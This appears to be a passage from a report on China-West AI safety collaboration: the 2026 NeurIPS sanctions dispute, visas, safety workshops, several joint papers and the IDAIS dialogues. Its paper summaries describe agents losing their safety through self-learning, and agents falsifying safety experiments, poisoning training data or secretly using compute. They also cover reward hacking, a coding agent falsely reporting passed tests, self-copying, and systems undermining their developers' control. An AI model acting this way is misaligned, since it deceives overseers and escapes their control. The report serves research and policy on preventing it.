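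The protests probably still explain why NeurIPS corrected the mistake so fast. The conference had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025. If they were spread across countries like the authors, about 9,000 of them worked in China, and NeurIPS could not easily have replaced them. CAST's statement came only hours before the apology, so the CCF's call two days earlier and the complaints from researchers elsewhere may have mattered more.

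### Which list covers whom

News reports often described the affected institutions simply as "sanctioned". The United States keeps several lists, and they restrict different things:

| List | Department | What it restricts | Chinese examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury | Almost all dealings, including services | None of the institutions below |
| Chinese military-industrial companies list | Treasury | Trading the company's shares and bonds | Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii |
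| Entity List | Commerce | Sending American goods, software and technology | Huawei, SenseTime, Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology, BAAI |

The Treasury's search tool covers both of its lists, so a search for "Huawei" returned a match, which meant only that Americans could not invest in the company. An author who saw the match might reasonably have concluded that NeurIPS would reject the paper. Caixin's digest made the same mistake when it said Huawei, SenseTime and others were on the SDN list.

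The tool does not cover the Entity List, which a different department maintains, so even the mistaken rule gave NeurIPS no clear reason to reject a paper from Beihang or BAAI. But the handbook also referred to "trade restrictions" in general, and a researcher at Beihang could easily have taken that to include the Entity List. Researchers at unlisted universities also had reason to worry if they had a co-author at Huawei.

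The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars anyone on the SDN list and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with a listed party. NeurIPS accepts papers from everyone else. The page wrongly says that OFAC is part of the State Department, and NeurIPS's current handbook (2026) directs authors to "U.S. State Department Guidelines". It would be sensible to fix this too, since a misleading link caused the earlier dispute.

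It is unclear whether US law requires even the narrower ban. In 2004 OFAC dropped a requirement that journals get permission before editing papers from countries under US embargoes. It allowed ordinary peer review and copy-editing, but said that substantially rewriting a paper for a sanctioned party might still be a prohibited service. That decision concerned embargoed countries, so it may not protect a conference that reviews a paper from someone on the SDN list. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* says that no court has directly decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. This matters little for Chinese AI safety research as long as the country's main research institutions stay off the SDN list.

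### The IEEE's ban on Huawei reviewers

Seven years earlier, Chinese researchers had protested a similar restriction. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society based in New York that publishes many computer science journals, then barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, although they could still submit their own. The CCF protested, and the IEEE lifted the ban within days.

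The IEEE acted after the Commerce Department clarified that its export rules did not prevent Huawei employees from reviewing. NeurIPS changed its rule without any such statement from the Treasury. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that this makes the 2026 correction more fragile, because the foundation could reverse it if officials enforced the law differently. This worry is reasonable for people on the SDN list but less convincing for Huawei, because the Treasury list that names the company restricts only investment, so stricter enforcement would still not cover peer review.

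In both cases, an American organisation applied the law more broadly than it had to, and many Chinese researchers objected. A small safety workshop or journal that made the same mistake might not draw such a protest. If it turned away a paper, the author might never learn that the law allowed the organisers to accept it.

### What CAST kept, and whether Chinese researchers stayed away

CAST did not withdraw its measures after the apology. By April it had kept its position, according to The Wire China, and there seems to have been no later announcement ending them. The measures are narrower than many reports suggested. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) contains three points:

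- It will not accept applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026, and will spend the money on other conferences.
- Applicants for projects that CAST funds can't present a NeurIPS 2026 paper as one of their main achievements.
- It still recognises the academic influence of such papers if a Chinese national society evaluates them fairly.

The statement does not require universities to ignore the papers in promotion decisions, and the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds much more research than CAST, is a separate body. The statement also does not ban submissions, so a professor at Tsinghua could submit a paper and pay for the trip from another grant without breaking any CAST rule.

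Researchers may still stay away because they don't know how their employers will react. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair at NeurIPS, a senior reviewing role, told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would count as "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because the co-authors worked in different places and had different priorities. Every member of such a team would have to accept the risk, so the dispute could have discouraged joint papers more than papers written entirely in China.

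No published figures yet show whether submissions or acceptances from China fell. NeurIPS 2026 is due to open in Sydney on 6 December, and its organisers do not seem to have released numbers by country. A simple comparison with 2025 could understate the effect, because the share of authors working in China had been rising by almost five percentage points a year. Even an unchanged share in 2026 would be well below the trend.

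ICML 2026 is a good comparison because its papers were due in January, before the dispute. If the Chinese share rose there and fell at NeurIPS, the boycott would be a likely cause. Chinese researchers also had a strong showing at ICLR in April, but they had submitted those papers the previous autumn, so that result can't be used to judge the boycott's effect. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions* nonetheless suggests that the result shows political tension has not deterred Chinese researchers.

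The dispute also strengthened the case for Chinese alternatives. Soon afterwards, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how the conferences could become more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one of them. Wu Lijun, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote that researchers could not always tie their fate to "rules formulated by others". A strong conference in Beijing could attract foreigners, but Western students would have less reason to go if their universities gave them little credit for a paper there.

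Chinese researchers still help organise NeurIPS. Its 2026 committee includes Wang Yisen of Peking University, who helps run the tutorials, and someone from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. But *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* reports that nobody from a mainland institution was on the foundation's board in 2025. A board member in Beijing might have noticed, before the handbook came out, how Chinese readers would understand the link.

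### Visas and the choice of sites

All three conferences have often met outside the United States in recent years:

| Year | NeurIPS | ICLR | ICML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | New Orleans | Kigali | Hawaii |
| 2024 | Vancouver | Vienna | Vienna |
| 2025 | San Diego and Mexico City | Singapore | Vancouver |
| 2026 | Sydney, Atlanta and Paris | Rio de Janeiro | Seoul |

Visas are one obstacle for Chinese researchers who want to attend conferences in the United States. When NeurIPS added a site in Mexico City in 2025, its organisers cited visa problems as well as growing attendance. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the effort of getting an American visa was part of why he had never attended NeurIPS. Proclamation 10043 does not cover short conference trips, but a Chinese researcher's visa may still arrive too late.

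Moving a conference out of the United States doesn't solve the visa problem if the new host country is also strict. Jiang's *NeurIPS, the ‘AI Olympics’, gets new hurdles in Canada* reports that some Chinese researchers could not get visas for the 2024 conference in Canada.

A second site helps people who can't enter the first country, but it may separate them from the researchers they hoped to meet. In 2025, 463 people attended in Mexico City, compared with about 24,500 in San Diego. Workshops are more evenly spread in 2026, with 48 accepted for Sydney, 28 for Paris and 26 for Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). A safety researcher from Shanghai who goes to Sydney might still miss an American colleague who goes to Atlanta to save money.

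Moving the meeting abroad also doesn't exempt it from US sanctions. The NeurIPS dispute arose even though that year's main site was in Australia, because the foundation that accepts the papers is in California. Some researchers therefore suggested moving the foundation abroad. That would loosen its ties to American law, but its American reviewers and organisers would still have to obey US sanctions. Moving the meeting doesn't remove Chinese travel restrictions either, since an Alibaba engineer who needs approval to leave China would need it for both Sydney and San Diego.

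### Safety workshops and forums

Chinese safety researchers regularly present at the main conferences. For example, Yang Yaodong's alignment group at Peking University presented two training methods in 2024:

- Safe RLHF, at ICLR, uses one model to score a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and another to score them for harm. The chatbot then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a set limit.
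- Aligner, at NeurIPS, is a small model that corrects the answers of a larger one, so developers don't have to retrain the larger model.

Workshops are better places to start a collaboration than main conference sessions because they are smaller and bring together people who work on the same problem. At least six of the 48 workshops planned for Sydney in 2026 have titles about alignment, agent safety, evaluation or understanding how models work, including "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond" and "Who Verifies the Agents?". A workshop in Paris will cover the security of language models.

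The official list doesn't name the organisers or speakers, so it doesn't show how many come from China, but the workshops' own websites usually name them. NeurIPS allows at most eight organisers per workshop, so someone could check the organisers of all six Sydney workshops by looking up no more than 48 people. Such a count would reveal ties that paper databases miss, because organisers in Beijing and London may spend months choosing speakers together without writing a paper.

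Specialist alignment meetings are harder to study. FAR.AI, a Californian safety research non-profit, holds invitation-only Alignment Workshops, some timed to coincide with a large conference nearby. It posts recordings of many talks, so one could count the speakers from China. The recordings would not show who was in the audience, or who declined an invitation because of visa problems or a cautious employer.

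Prominent Western researchers have spoken at safety forums in China for several years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Canada-based pioneer of neural networks, spoke by video at BAAI's conference in June 2023. Max Tegmark spoke there the following year. Yoshua Bengio spoke at the BAAI conference in June 2025, less than three months after the United States put BAAI on the Entity List. Hinton travelled to Shanghai for the World AI Conference that July, and Bengio spoke at Concordia AI's forum there in 2026.

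Bengio's 2025 talk shows that a listing does not necessarily end such visits. But Bengio works in Canada and is famous enough to ignore some professional risks. A junior researcher with federal grants at an American university might well refuse the same invitation.

These forums give Western warnings about AI a large Chinese audience, but they probably lead to fewer joint experiments than the big conferences do. Their best-known guests are senior scientists with little time for a new project, and those who speak by video can't meet students afterwards. Paying for a few Western doctoral students to attend a safety forum in Beijing, or for Chinese students to attend a workshop in Sydney, might start more collaborations than inviting another famous speaker would.

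## Joint technical safety papers, case by case

Researchers at Chinese and Western institutions have jointly written surveys, policy proposals and experimental papers on AI safety. Six papers from 2023 to 2025 show this range. Only two report new experiments, and 21 people worked on more than one of the six.

Each of the six papers is mainly about safety and has authors or named contributors at institutions in China and in at least one Western country. Affiliations are as printed on the papers. A 2025 paper on refusals by researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft may not qualify, because its Microsoft authors may have worked in Beijing. If it does qualify, it would be the clearest case involving an institution on the Entity List.

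### The alignment survey led from Peking University

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) wrote *AI Alignment* to explain alignment research to newcomers and fit it into one framework. Sixteen of the 24 authors were at Peking University, two at Cambridge, two at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), and one each at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California. The other two, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, listed no institution.

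The survey doesn't describe how the team formed, but there are some clues. Yang Yaodong, who runs the Peking University alignment group, had studied and taught in London. Two authors, Duan Yawen and He Zhonghao, were at Cambridge, as was David Krueger, a safety researcher whom the authors thank for comments. The four lead authors and Yang were in Beijing, so the Peking University group probably did most of the writing.

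The authors define an aligned system by four properties, which they abbreviate as RICE:

- Robustness: it keeps behaving well in unfamiliar situations and when someone tries to make it misbehave.
- Interpretability: people can understand how it reaches its decisions.
- Controllability: people can direct it, correct it and stop it.
- Ethicality: it respects moral and social norms.

"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" describes alignment as a cycle. In "forward alignment", developers train a system to meet a set of requirements. In "backward alignment", developers and outsiders check whether the system meets them, set rules for its use and revise the requirements for the next round of training.

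A company building a chatbot to answer medical questions might have people compare pairs of its answers, train a second model to predict which answer they would prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, can fail if the chatbot learns to give answers that please people but aren't right, which researchers call reward hacking.

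Training can also teach a system the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an AI player seemed to have learned to collect a coin, but it had learned to reach the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the player often ignored it. Similarly, a chatbot could behave well on its training questions and badly on new ones.

Next, testers try to provoke dangerous answers, researchers examine the model's internal workings, and auditors or regulators may limit its use. If testers find that the chatbot guesses at doses when unsure, the company can add a requirement to admit uncertainty and retrain it.

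Ji and colleagues also discuss why human feedback may contain too little information to teach a system what people want. Someone who judges mathematical proofs may prefer a false proof that looks convincing to a sound one that is hard to follow. If the person can only mark one proof as better, the system learns to be convincing. Written comments or a conversation would give it more detail about what the person wanted.

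The framework counts laws and audits as part of alignment, although many researchers would put them under governance. This breadth helps newcomers see how the parts of the field connect, but also means two people who both work on "alignment" may have little in common. The survey reviews other people's results, so it is more useful as a textbook than as evidence that Chinese and Western teams can run experiments together.

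### The position paper in *Science*

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) is the joint paper with the most famous authors. It contains no experiments. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and estimates that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. *Science* published it in May 2024.

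Four of the 25 authors worked at Chinese institutions: three at Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi at East China University of Political Science and Law. The authors proposed rules that would take effect automatically once AI reached particular levels of ability, so people who disagree about the speed of progress could still accept them. Someone who expects slow progress gives up little by accepting a strict rule that may not apply for decades.

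The author list shows that senior scientists in both countries were willing to endorse the same recommendations, but they may not have done any research together.

### Policy recommendations from a two-day workshop

The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that organises IDAIS, brought 20 people together for two days to discuss what could go wrong when AI agents take over AI research. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code. IDAIS participants had said in 2024 that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help, but it was unclear what meaningful approval would involve.

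*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the workshop's answer. Seven of the 13 authors were at Western organisations: four at the Safe AI Forum and one each at Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the Mila institute in Montreal. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. The other six authors were at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan, Tsinghua and Concordia AI.

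The authors set two thresholds and say what a company should have in place before it reaches each one. A company reaches the first when AI agents do most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up the agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, the company should be able to:

- understand the details of its training, testing and safety checks that matter most for safety, even if agents do much of the work;
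- detect agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting a training run that nobody approved.

The worry is that an agent with the wrong goals could falsify a safety experiment, add dangerous material to the next model's training data or secretly use the company's computers for its own project. The staff may not notice if they no longer understand how the company trains its models.

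The second threshold is about speed. AI agents reach it if they can improve to catastrophic abilities within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before then, the company should be ready to:

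- tell its home government quickly about new catastrophic risks, including those from systems that it uses only internally;
- stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing its most important software.

These last two recommendations suit a group from rival countries. A Chinese company would report to Beijing and an American one to Washington, so neither government would have to tell the other anything. Each company would also have to defend itself against very well-resourced hackers, who could include the other country's spies.

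The authors don't say who contributed what, but some of them had worked on related problems. Pan Xudong and Yang Min of Fudan had reported in 2024 that AI systems could copy themselves. The same year, Joshua Clymer of Redwood had co-written an analysis of how an AI that copied itself might spread out of control.

The thresholds are not binding, and Clymer and colleagues describe them as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The test for the first threshold is hypothetical, because no company will lay off half its engineers to run it. For the second, they offer signs to watch, such as how fast algorithms are improving, but no specific measure. In April 2025, they estimated that most of the safety practices would take more than two years to prepare. They also thought that agents might be doing week-long software tasks by early 2027, so companies that waited until the threshold was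 close could start preparing too late.

### An experiment on agents that learn from experience

Some AI agents improve themselves as they work by keeping notes, building new tools or retraining the model they run on. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether such agents could become less safe even if nobody attacked them, which they call "misevolution".

Ten of the 11 authors were at mainland institutions, mainly Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The other, Wei Boyi, was at Princeton. The two lead authors did the work as interns at the Shanghai laboratory, under Liu Dongrui. The author list does not show how Wei joined the team or what Wei contributed.

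In one experiment, the team studied an agent that wrote code and learned from its own notes:

1. They used Qwen3-Coder-480B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, with software called SE-Agent that lets a model learn from its past attempts.
2. Before it had learned anything, they gave it the requests for harmful code in a safety test called RedCode-Gen. It refused 99.4% of them, and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded.
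3. The agent then went through three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems, and summarised strategies from its attempts.
4. They repeated the safety test with the same settings but added these strategies to the agent's instructions. It now refused only 54.4% of the requests, and 20.6% of the attacks succeeded.

Refusals fell by 45 percentage points. In the remaining 25% of cases, the agent apparently neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so a company that checked only the model before releasing it would have missed the problem.

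The notes came from ordinary programming tasks, in which an agent succeeds by finishing the job. They may have made the agent more likely to finish harmful jobs too. But the experiment compared an agent with notes to an agent without any, so some of the effect could come from adding a lot of text about programming to the instructions. Giving the agent equally long notes without strategies would separate the two explanations.

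The team also tested models that retrain themselves. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. The researchers ran this for 200 steps on two small Qwen models and measured safety every ten steps. The share of safe answers drifted down. Larger models that others had trained this way, and a version of Meta's Llama trained on tasks it had generated, were also less safe afterwards. Some of the Qwen models were base versions, which have had little or no training to refuse harmful requests, so they had less safety to lose than a finished chatbot.

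The change was more visible in an agent that operates a computer. After it trained itself, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

In another test, the team wrote 40 short case histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. The models often copied whatever had earned good feedback, even when it was wrong for the new case. One medical agent told a patient who had been shot to take deep breaths. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that made such choices in more than 60% of cases, though GPT-5 did so least often. The researchers wrote the histories to bring out the problem, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in real use.

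Shao and colleagues also found that agents built on leading models failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time. Newer, stronger models may do better, but a company can repeat the basic check on any model by retesting the agent after it has worked for a while.

### A study of chatbots that repeat their users' beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), by a much smaller team, examines whether ordinary use of chatbots could entrench false beliefs through a feedback loop. A chatbot learns opinions from people and repeats them. Its users may take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the next version of the chatbot then learns from their stronger opinions.

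Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University and He Zhonghao of Cambridge led the paper together, with two co-authors at Stanford and the University of Washington. Qiu and He had both worked on the large 2023 alignment survey before this smaller, closer project. The team presented the work at ICML 2025.

They began with a mathematical model. One AI and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the number of people in a crowd. Each user makes noisy measurements and hears the AI's estimate, and the AI hears every user's. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. The group ends up confident in a false value if:

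(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which an opinion's influence grows or shrinks each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, it is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the influence fades and the users' new measurements lead them to the truth. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4, so the influence grows every round and overwhelms the measurements. In simulations, the group's estimate converged on the truth when the factor was 0.9 and always converged on a false value when it was 1.1.

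In this model, false beliefs are certain above the threshold, but its users, unlike real people, never talk to each other or realise that the AI is repeating their own opinions. Their trust also stays the same however large the group is. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give less weight to each person in a large group, and that fact-checking could break the loop.

The team then simulated the loop in ordinary language. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people, with opinions taken from a debating forum on Reddit, and an "authority" that summarised everyone's opinions and sent the summary back. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored each opinion from 0 to 1. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the opinions started in two camps and after 200 rounds had clustered tightly around one view. But a single AI model played everyone, and its copies may adopt each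 other's views more easily than 100 different people would.

Finally, the team examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The range of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out, and stayed lower. In other cases it grew over time. The drops fit the theory, but a new version can also attract different users or change what people use it for, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

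### The deception survey

Two years after the alignment survey, the Peking University group led a second survey, on AI systems that mislead people. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists 58 contributors, including 33 at mainland Chinese institutions and ten at Western universities or the Safe AI Forum. The senior advisers included Yao and Zhang of Tsinghua, and Robert Trager and Philip Torr of Oxford. Half of the alignment survey's 24 authors also appear to have contributed.

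The survey defines deception by its effects, so researchers can look for it without settling whether a model has intentions. A statement is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It leads someone to act in a way that benefits the AI system, or could do so.
- The action is reasonable, given what the person now believes.
- That belief differs from what the system itself "believes".

Suppose a coding agent is rewarded whenever a user approves its work. It tells the user that a program passed every test, although its own records show a failure, and the user approves the program. This is deception under the survey's definition. If a chatbot invents a book title because it lacks the right information, and gains nothing from the user's mistake, the survey calls this a hallucination. The difference matters because better training data may reduce hallucinations, whereas a deceptive system may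 need tests that it can't recognise as tests.

According to *AI Deception*, three things combine to produce deception: training that rewards it, enough ability to plan and carry it out, and a situation that triggers it, such as weak supervision. Developers can address each one. In the coding example, they could reward the agent for its test records rather than for the user's approval, limit which files it can change, or check its work more often.

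Some of the survey's conclusions go further than the experiments it reviews can support. For instance, it says that removing deception from a system would necessarily damage its intelligence. The experiments show only that models sometimes deceive and that current training doesn't reliably stop them.

Huang Tiejun, one of the survey's advisers, listed Peking University as his affiliation but has also led BAAI, which the United States had added to the Entity List that March. A search for papers from listed institutions would miss this indirect link, which does not mean that BAAI itself took part.

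### How the teams formed

This table shows where the authors or contributors of each paper worked:

| Paper | Mainland China | Western countries | Elsewhere or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Bengio and colleagues | 4 | 19 | 2 |
| Clymer and colleagues | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Shao and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| *AI Deception* | 33 | 10 | 15 |

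The last column includes people in Hong Kong, Singapore and Israel, independent researchers, and a Microsoft researcher whose location is unclear. Only the workshop paper has similar numbers of people from China and the West, and its organisers had set out to get people from different countries to agree. Both experimental teams were mostly from one side.

The table has 135 entries but only about 112 different people, if matching names belong to the same person. Two people each worked on three of the papers. One is Duan Yawen, who was at Cambridge in 2023 and at Concordia AI by 2025. The other is Qiu, who seems to be the "Alex Qiu" listed under both Peking University and Anthropic on the deception survey. Both kept working with the Peking University group after taking on a new affiliation.

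Joint teams can form through careers like these, when a student or junior researcher goes abroad or comes back and keeps writing papers with former colleagues. Visiting posts and internships can also lead to joint teams. The two interns who led the misevolution study came from a Shanghai university, but a student from Princeton or Oxford could form similar ties during a summer at the same laboratory, if visas and university rules allowed it.

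Non-profits also bring researchers together. People from the Safe AI Forum and Concordia AI worked on both the workshop paper and the deception survey. A professor at Fudan who has never met anyone at Redwood Research can get to know them at a workshop someone else has arranged and paid for. But this gives a few organisers a lot of influence over who meets whom and which topics they discuss.

Researchers in different countries can work on the same models when anyone can download them. The Shanghai team used Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and graded some of the answers with a version of Llama that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had adapted for the purpose. One of the team's safety tests, HEx-PHI, came from Qi Xiangyu and colleagues at American institutions. A group in Princeton could download the same models and repeat much of the work without sending anything to Shanghai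 or asking a company for permission. Retraining experiments like those in the misevolution study depend on downloadable models, because researchers can't normally change the parameters of a closed model.

Closed models are still useful for studying what a chatbot says. Qiu and colleagues ran their simulations on models from OpenAI and xAI, and the Shanghai team also tested several closed models. Some American companies do not offer their models in mainland China, so a partner abroad may be able to provide access. But a company can change or withdraw its model, and then nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

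Companies rarely work with each other in these papers. The closest example is the deception survey, which lists three people from Alibaba, one from Tencent, one from Microsoft Research, and Qiu with an Anthropic affiliation. All are listed among the contributors and technical advisers, a label that could cover anything from writing a chapter to commenting on a draft. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that companies in rival countries work together when they have complementary roles in a supply chain or when their products need to be compatible. Neither reason applies strongly to companies that sell competing chatbots. A joint safety test might also reveal how a model works or where it fails.

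### Why these papers may not be typical

The six papers are easy to find because they have famous authors, organisations that promote them or striking results. An ordinary joint safety paper is probably a small technical paper by people little known outside their field, more like the misevolution study than the *Science* article. China is the leading foreign partner in a field with thousands of American papers, so a few non-profits and one group in Beijing can't have produced most of the joint papers.

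The overlap between the teams may also be misleading, because a search for joint papers that follows well-known names will keep finding the same people. It would miss a paper by a doctoral student in Illinois and a former classmate in Hangzhou.

All six teams also finished their papers, so these cases can show how joint work happens but not how often it fails.

A random sample of 50 joint safety papers from ETO's dataset would give a better picture. Someone could check the affiliations and ask the authors how they met, who ran the experiments and whether they still work together. Asking them about abandoned projects would cover some of what published papers leave out.

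## Scientists' dialogues, shared reports and official talks

Senior Chinese and Western scientists have met five times since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and published a joint statement each time. The talks gave the scientists access to Chinese officials and helped start some joint research, but there is little evidence that the talks changed any government's policy. The American and Chinese governments restarted talks with each other on AI in 2026. They have promised to keep humans involved in military decisions and to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but have given few details of how either promise would work.

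### Who runs IDAIS

Four professors founded the dialogues: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. IDAIS first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's summit at Bletchley.

The non-profit FAR.AI developed the first meeting with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum began as a project within FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024. The Forum usually works with a partner. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, helped with the Venice meeting. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, helped with the one in Shanghai. China's rules on foreign non-profits make a local partner especially useful there.

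In *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, the Packard Foundation, an American charity, lists two grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The Forum may have other donors, and its partners probably pay some of the costs.

### How the scientists agree on a statement

In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day discussing their research plans and possible regulations, then agreed on a text. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The Venice meeting was similar, but the second-day guests were policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Participants sign the statements by name, and IDAIS publishes them in English and Chinese. Its public records include no drafts, so outsiders can't tell what the group dropped to reach agreement.

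The English and Chinese texts don't always match. The English version of the London statement ends with a warning that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation, printed in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a mistake, and no recommendation depends on it. But a similar mistake in a rule about what AI systems may do could leave the two sides with different understandings of what they had agreed to.

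| Meeting | Date | What the statement added |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | A general call for coordinated research and regulation |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | Ways to prove that systems are safe, and plans for emergencies |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | A warning that some AI systems already deceive their developers |
| London | April 2026 | A warning about criminals and terrorists who use AI |

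### From red lines to present dangers

The Oxford statement called global action on AI safety "critical", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from Russell's research centre. Five months later, the Beijing statement was much more specific. It said that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", in the wording quoted by Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*;
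- seek undue power or influence;
- help people build weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own;
- deceive its developers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Some of these red lines concern what a system is able to do, so a developer could cross one before any harm happened. For example, a model that could copy itself to another computer without permission would cross a line even if it had only done so in a test. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked governments to enforce the red lines through national rules and international agreements.

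IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting, proposed that developers of the most advanced systems should have to show their own country's authorities that the systems would not cross the Beijing lines. An international body would coordinate the national authorities and could later set verification standards, which would give each country some way to check the others' claims. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which reprinted the text, countries could enforce those standards by making market access depend on compliance.

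The signatories at the Shanghai meeting wrote that one of the feared behaviours had already appeared, with some AI systems both able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for safety tests before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, and more research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI reported the agreement as the "Shanghai Consensus".

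### The London warning

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London, was about what people could do with AI. The signatories of its statement predicted that, within a year, people and groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only governments used to have. They wrote that the best systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Far more people could now attempt an attack on a hospital or a power grid, which might once have taken a team of specialists weeks to prepare, and they could attack many targets at once.

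They expected the misuse of biology to follow the same course more slowly. In two years, the leading systems had gone from scoring well below scientists with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory instructions and troubleshooting experiments. By mid-2025, they could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. Existing safeguards were "fragile and routinely bypassed", particularly on open-weight models.

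Tsinghua AIR prints the full list of recommendations, which include:

- Governments and developers should agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model must undergo testing before release and, if necessary, wait. A legal agreement should back this up, because voluntary promises are not enough.
- Developers should let trusted defenders use a powerful new model early, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.
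- Countries should share signs of AI-enabled attacks with each other.
- Developers of open-weight models should remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.
- Companies that make DNA to order should have to check every order for dangerous sequences.

The signatories thought delays mattered most for open-weight models, because a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. The Chinese scientists' signatures are significant because Alibaba and other Chinese companies release many of their leading models with open weights.

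Between the Beijing and London meetings, the scientists went from ruling out cyberattacks by AI systems to asking how societies could survive attacks that were already possible. The models' abilities explain much of the change. Focusing on criminals may also have made agreement easier, because they threaten both China and the United States. The London statement deals only with "non-state actors", so its signatories did not have to discuss hacking by either government. But the scientists did not move steadily towards misuse. Each meeting seems to have had its own theme, and the Shanghai meeting, nine months before the London one, was about loss of control.

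### A seminar at Tsinghua

In March 2026, Heide led a Safe AI Forum delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for a joint seminar on AI safety with Yao and other researchers, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Such a seminar can reach people who would never be invited to an IDAIS meeting, such as doctoral students with no contacts abroad. It is not known whether any joint project followed. Yao signed the London statement a month later, so the visit may have been partly to prepare for that meeting.

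The paper by Clymer and colleagues is better evidence of joint research. It came out of a Forum workshop and built on the first Beijing red line. The survey *AI Deception* came out later in the same year as the Shanghai statement on that subject, and three of its senior advisers, Yao, Zhang and Robert Trager of Oxford, had signed the statement. The Peking University group that led the survey already worked on alignment, so it might well have written it without the statement.

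Researchers have also come to the dialogues because of their experiments. Pan Xudong of Fudan and Xu Wei of Tsinghua both signed their first IDAIS statement in Shanghai. Pan had reported that AI systems could copy themselves, and Xu's team had found models covering up their harmful actions.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a regular scientific report on advanced AI. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the second edition, told China Daily that the aim was to build "a shared evidence base", because officials had not agreed even on the technical facts.

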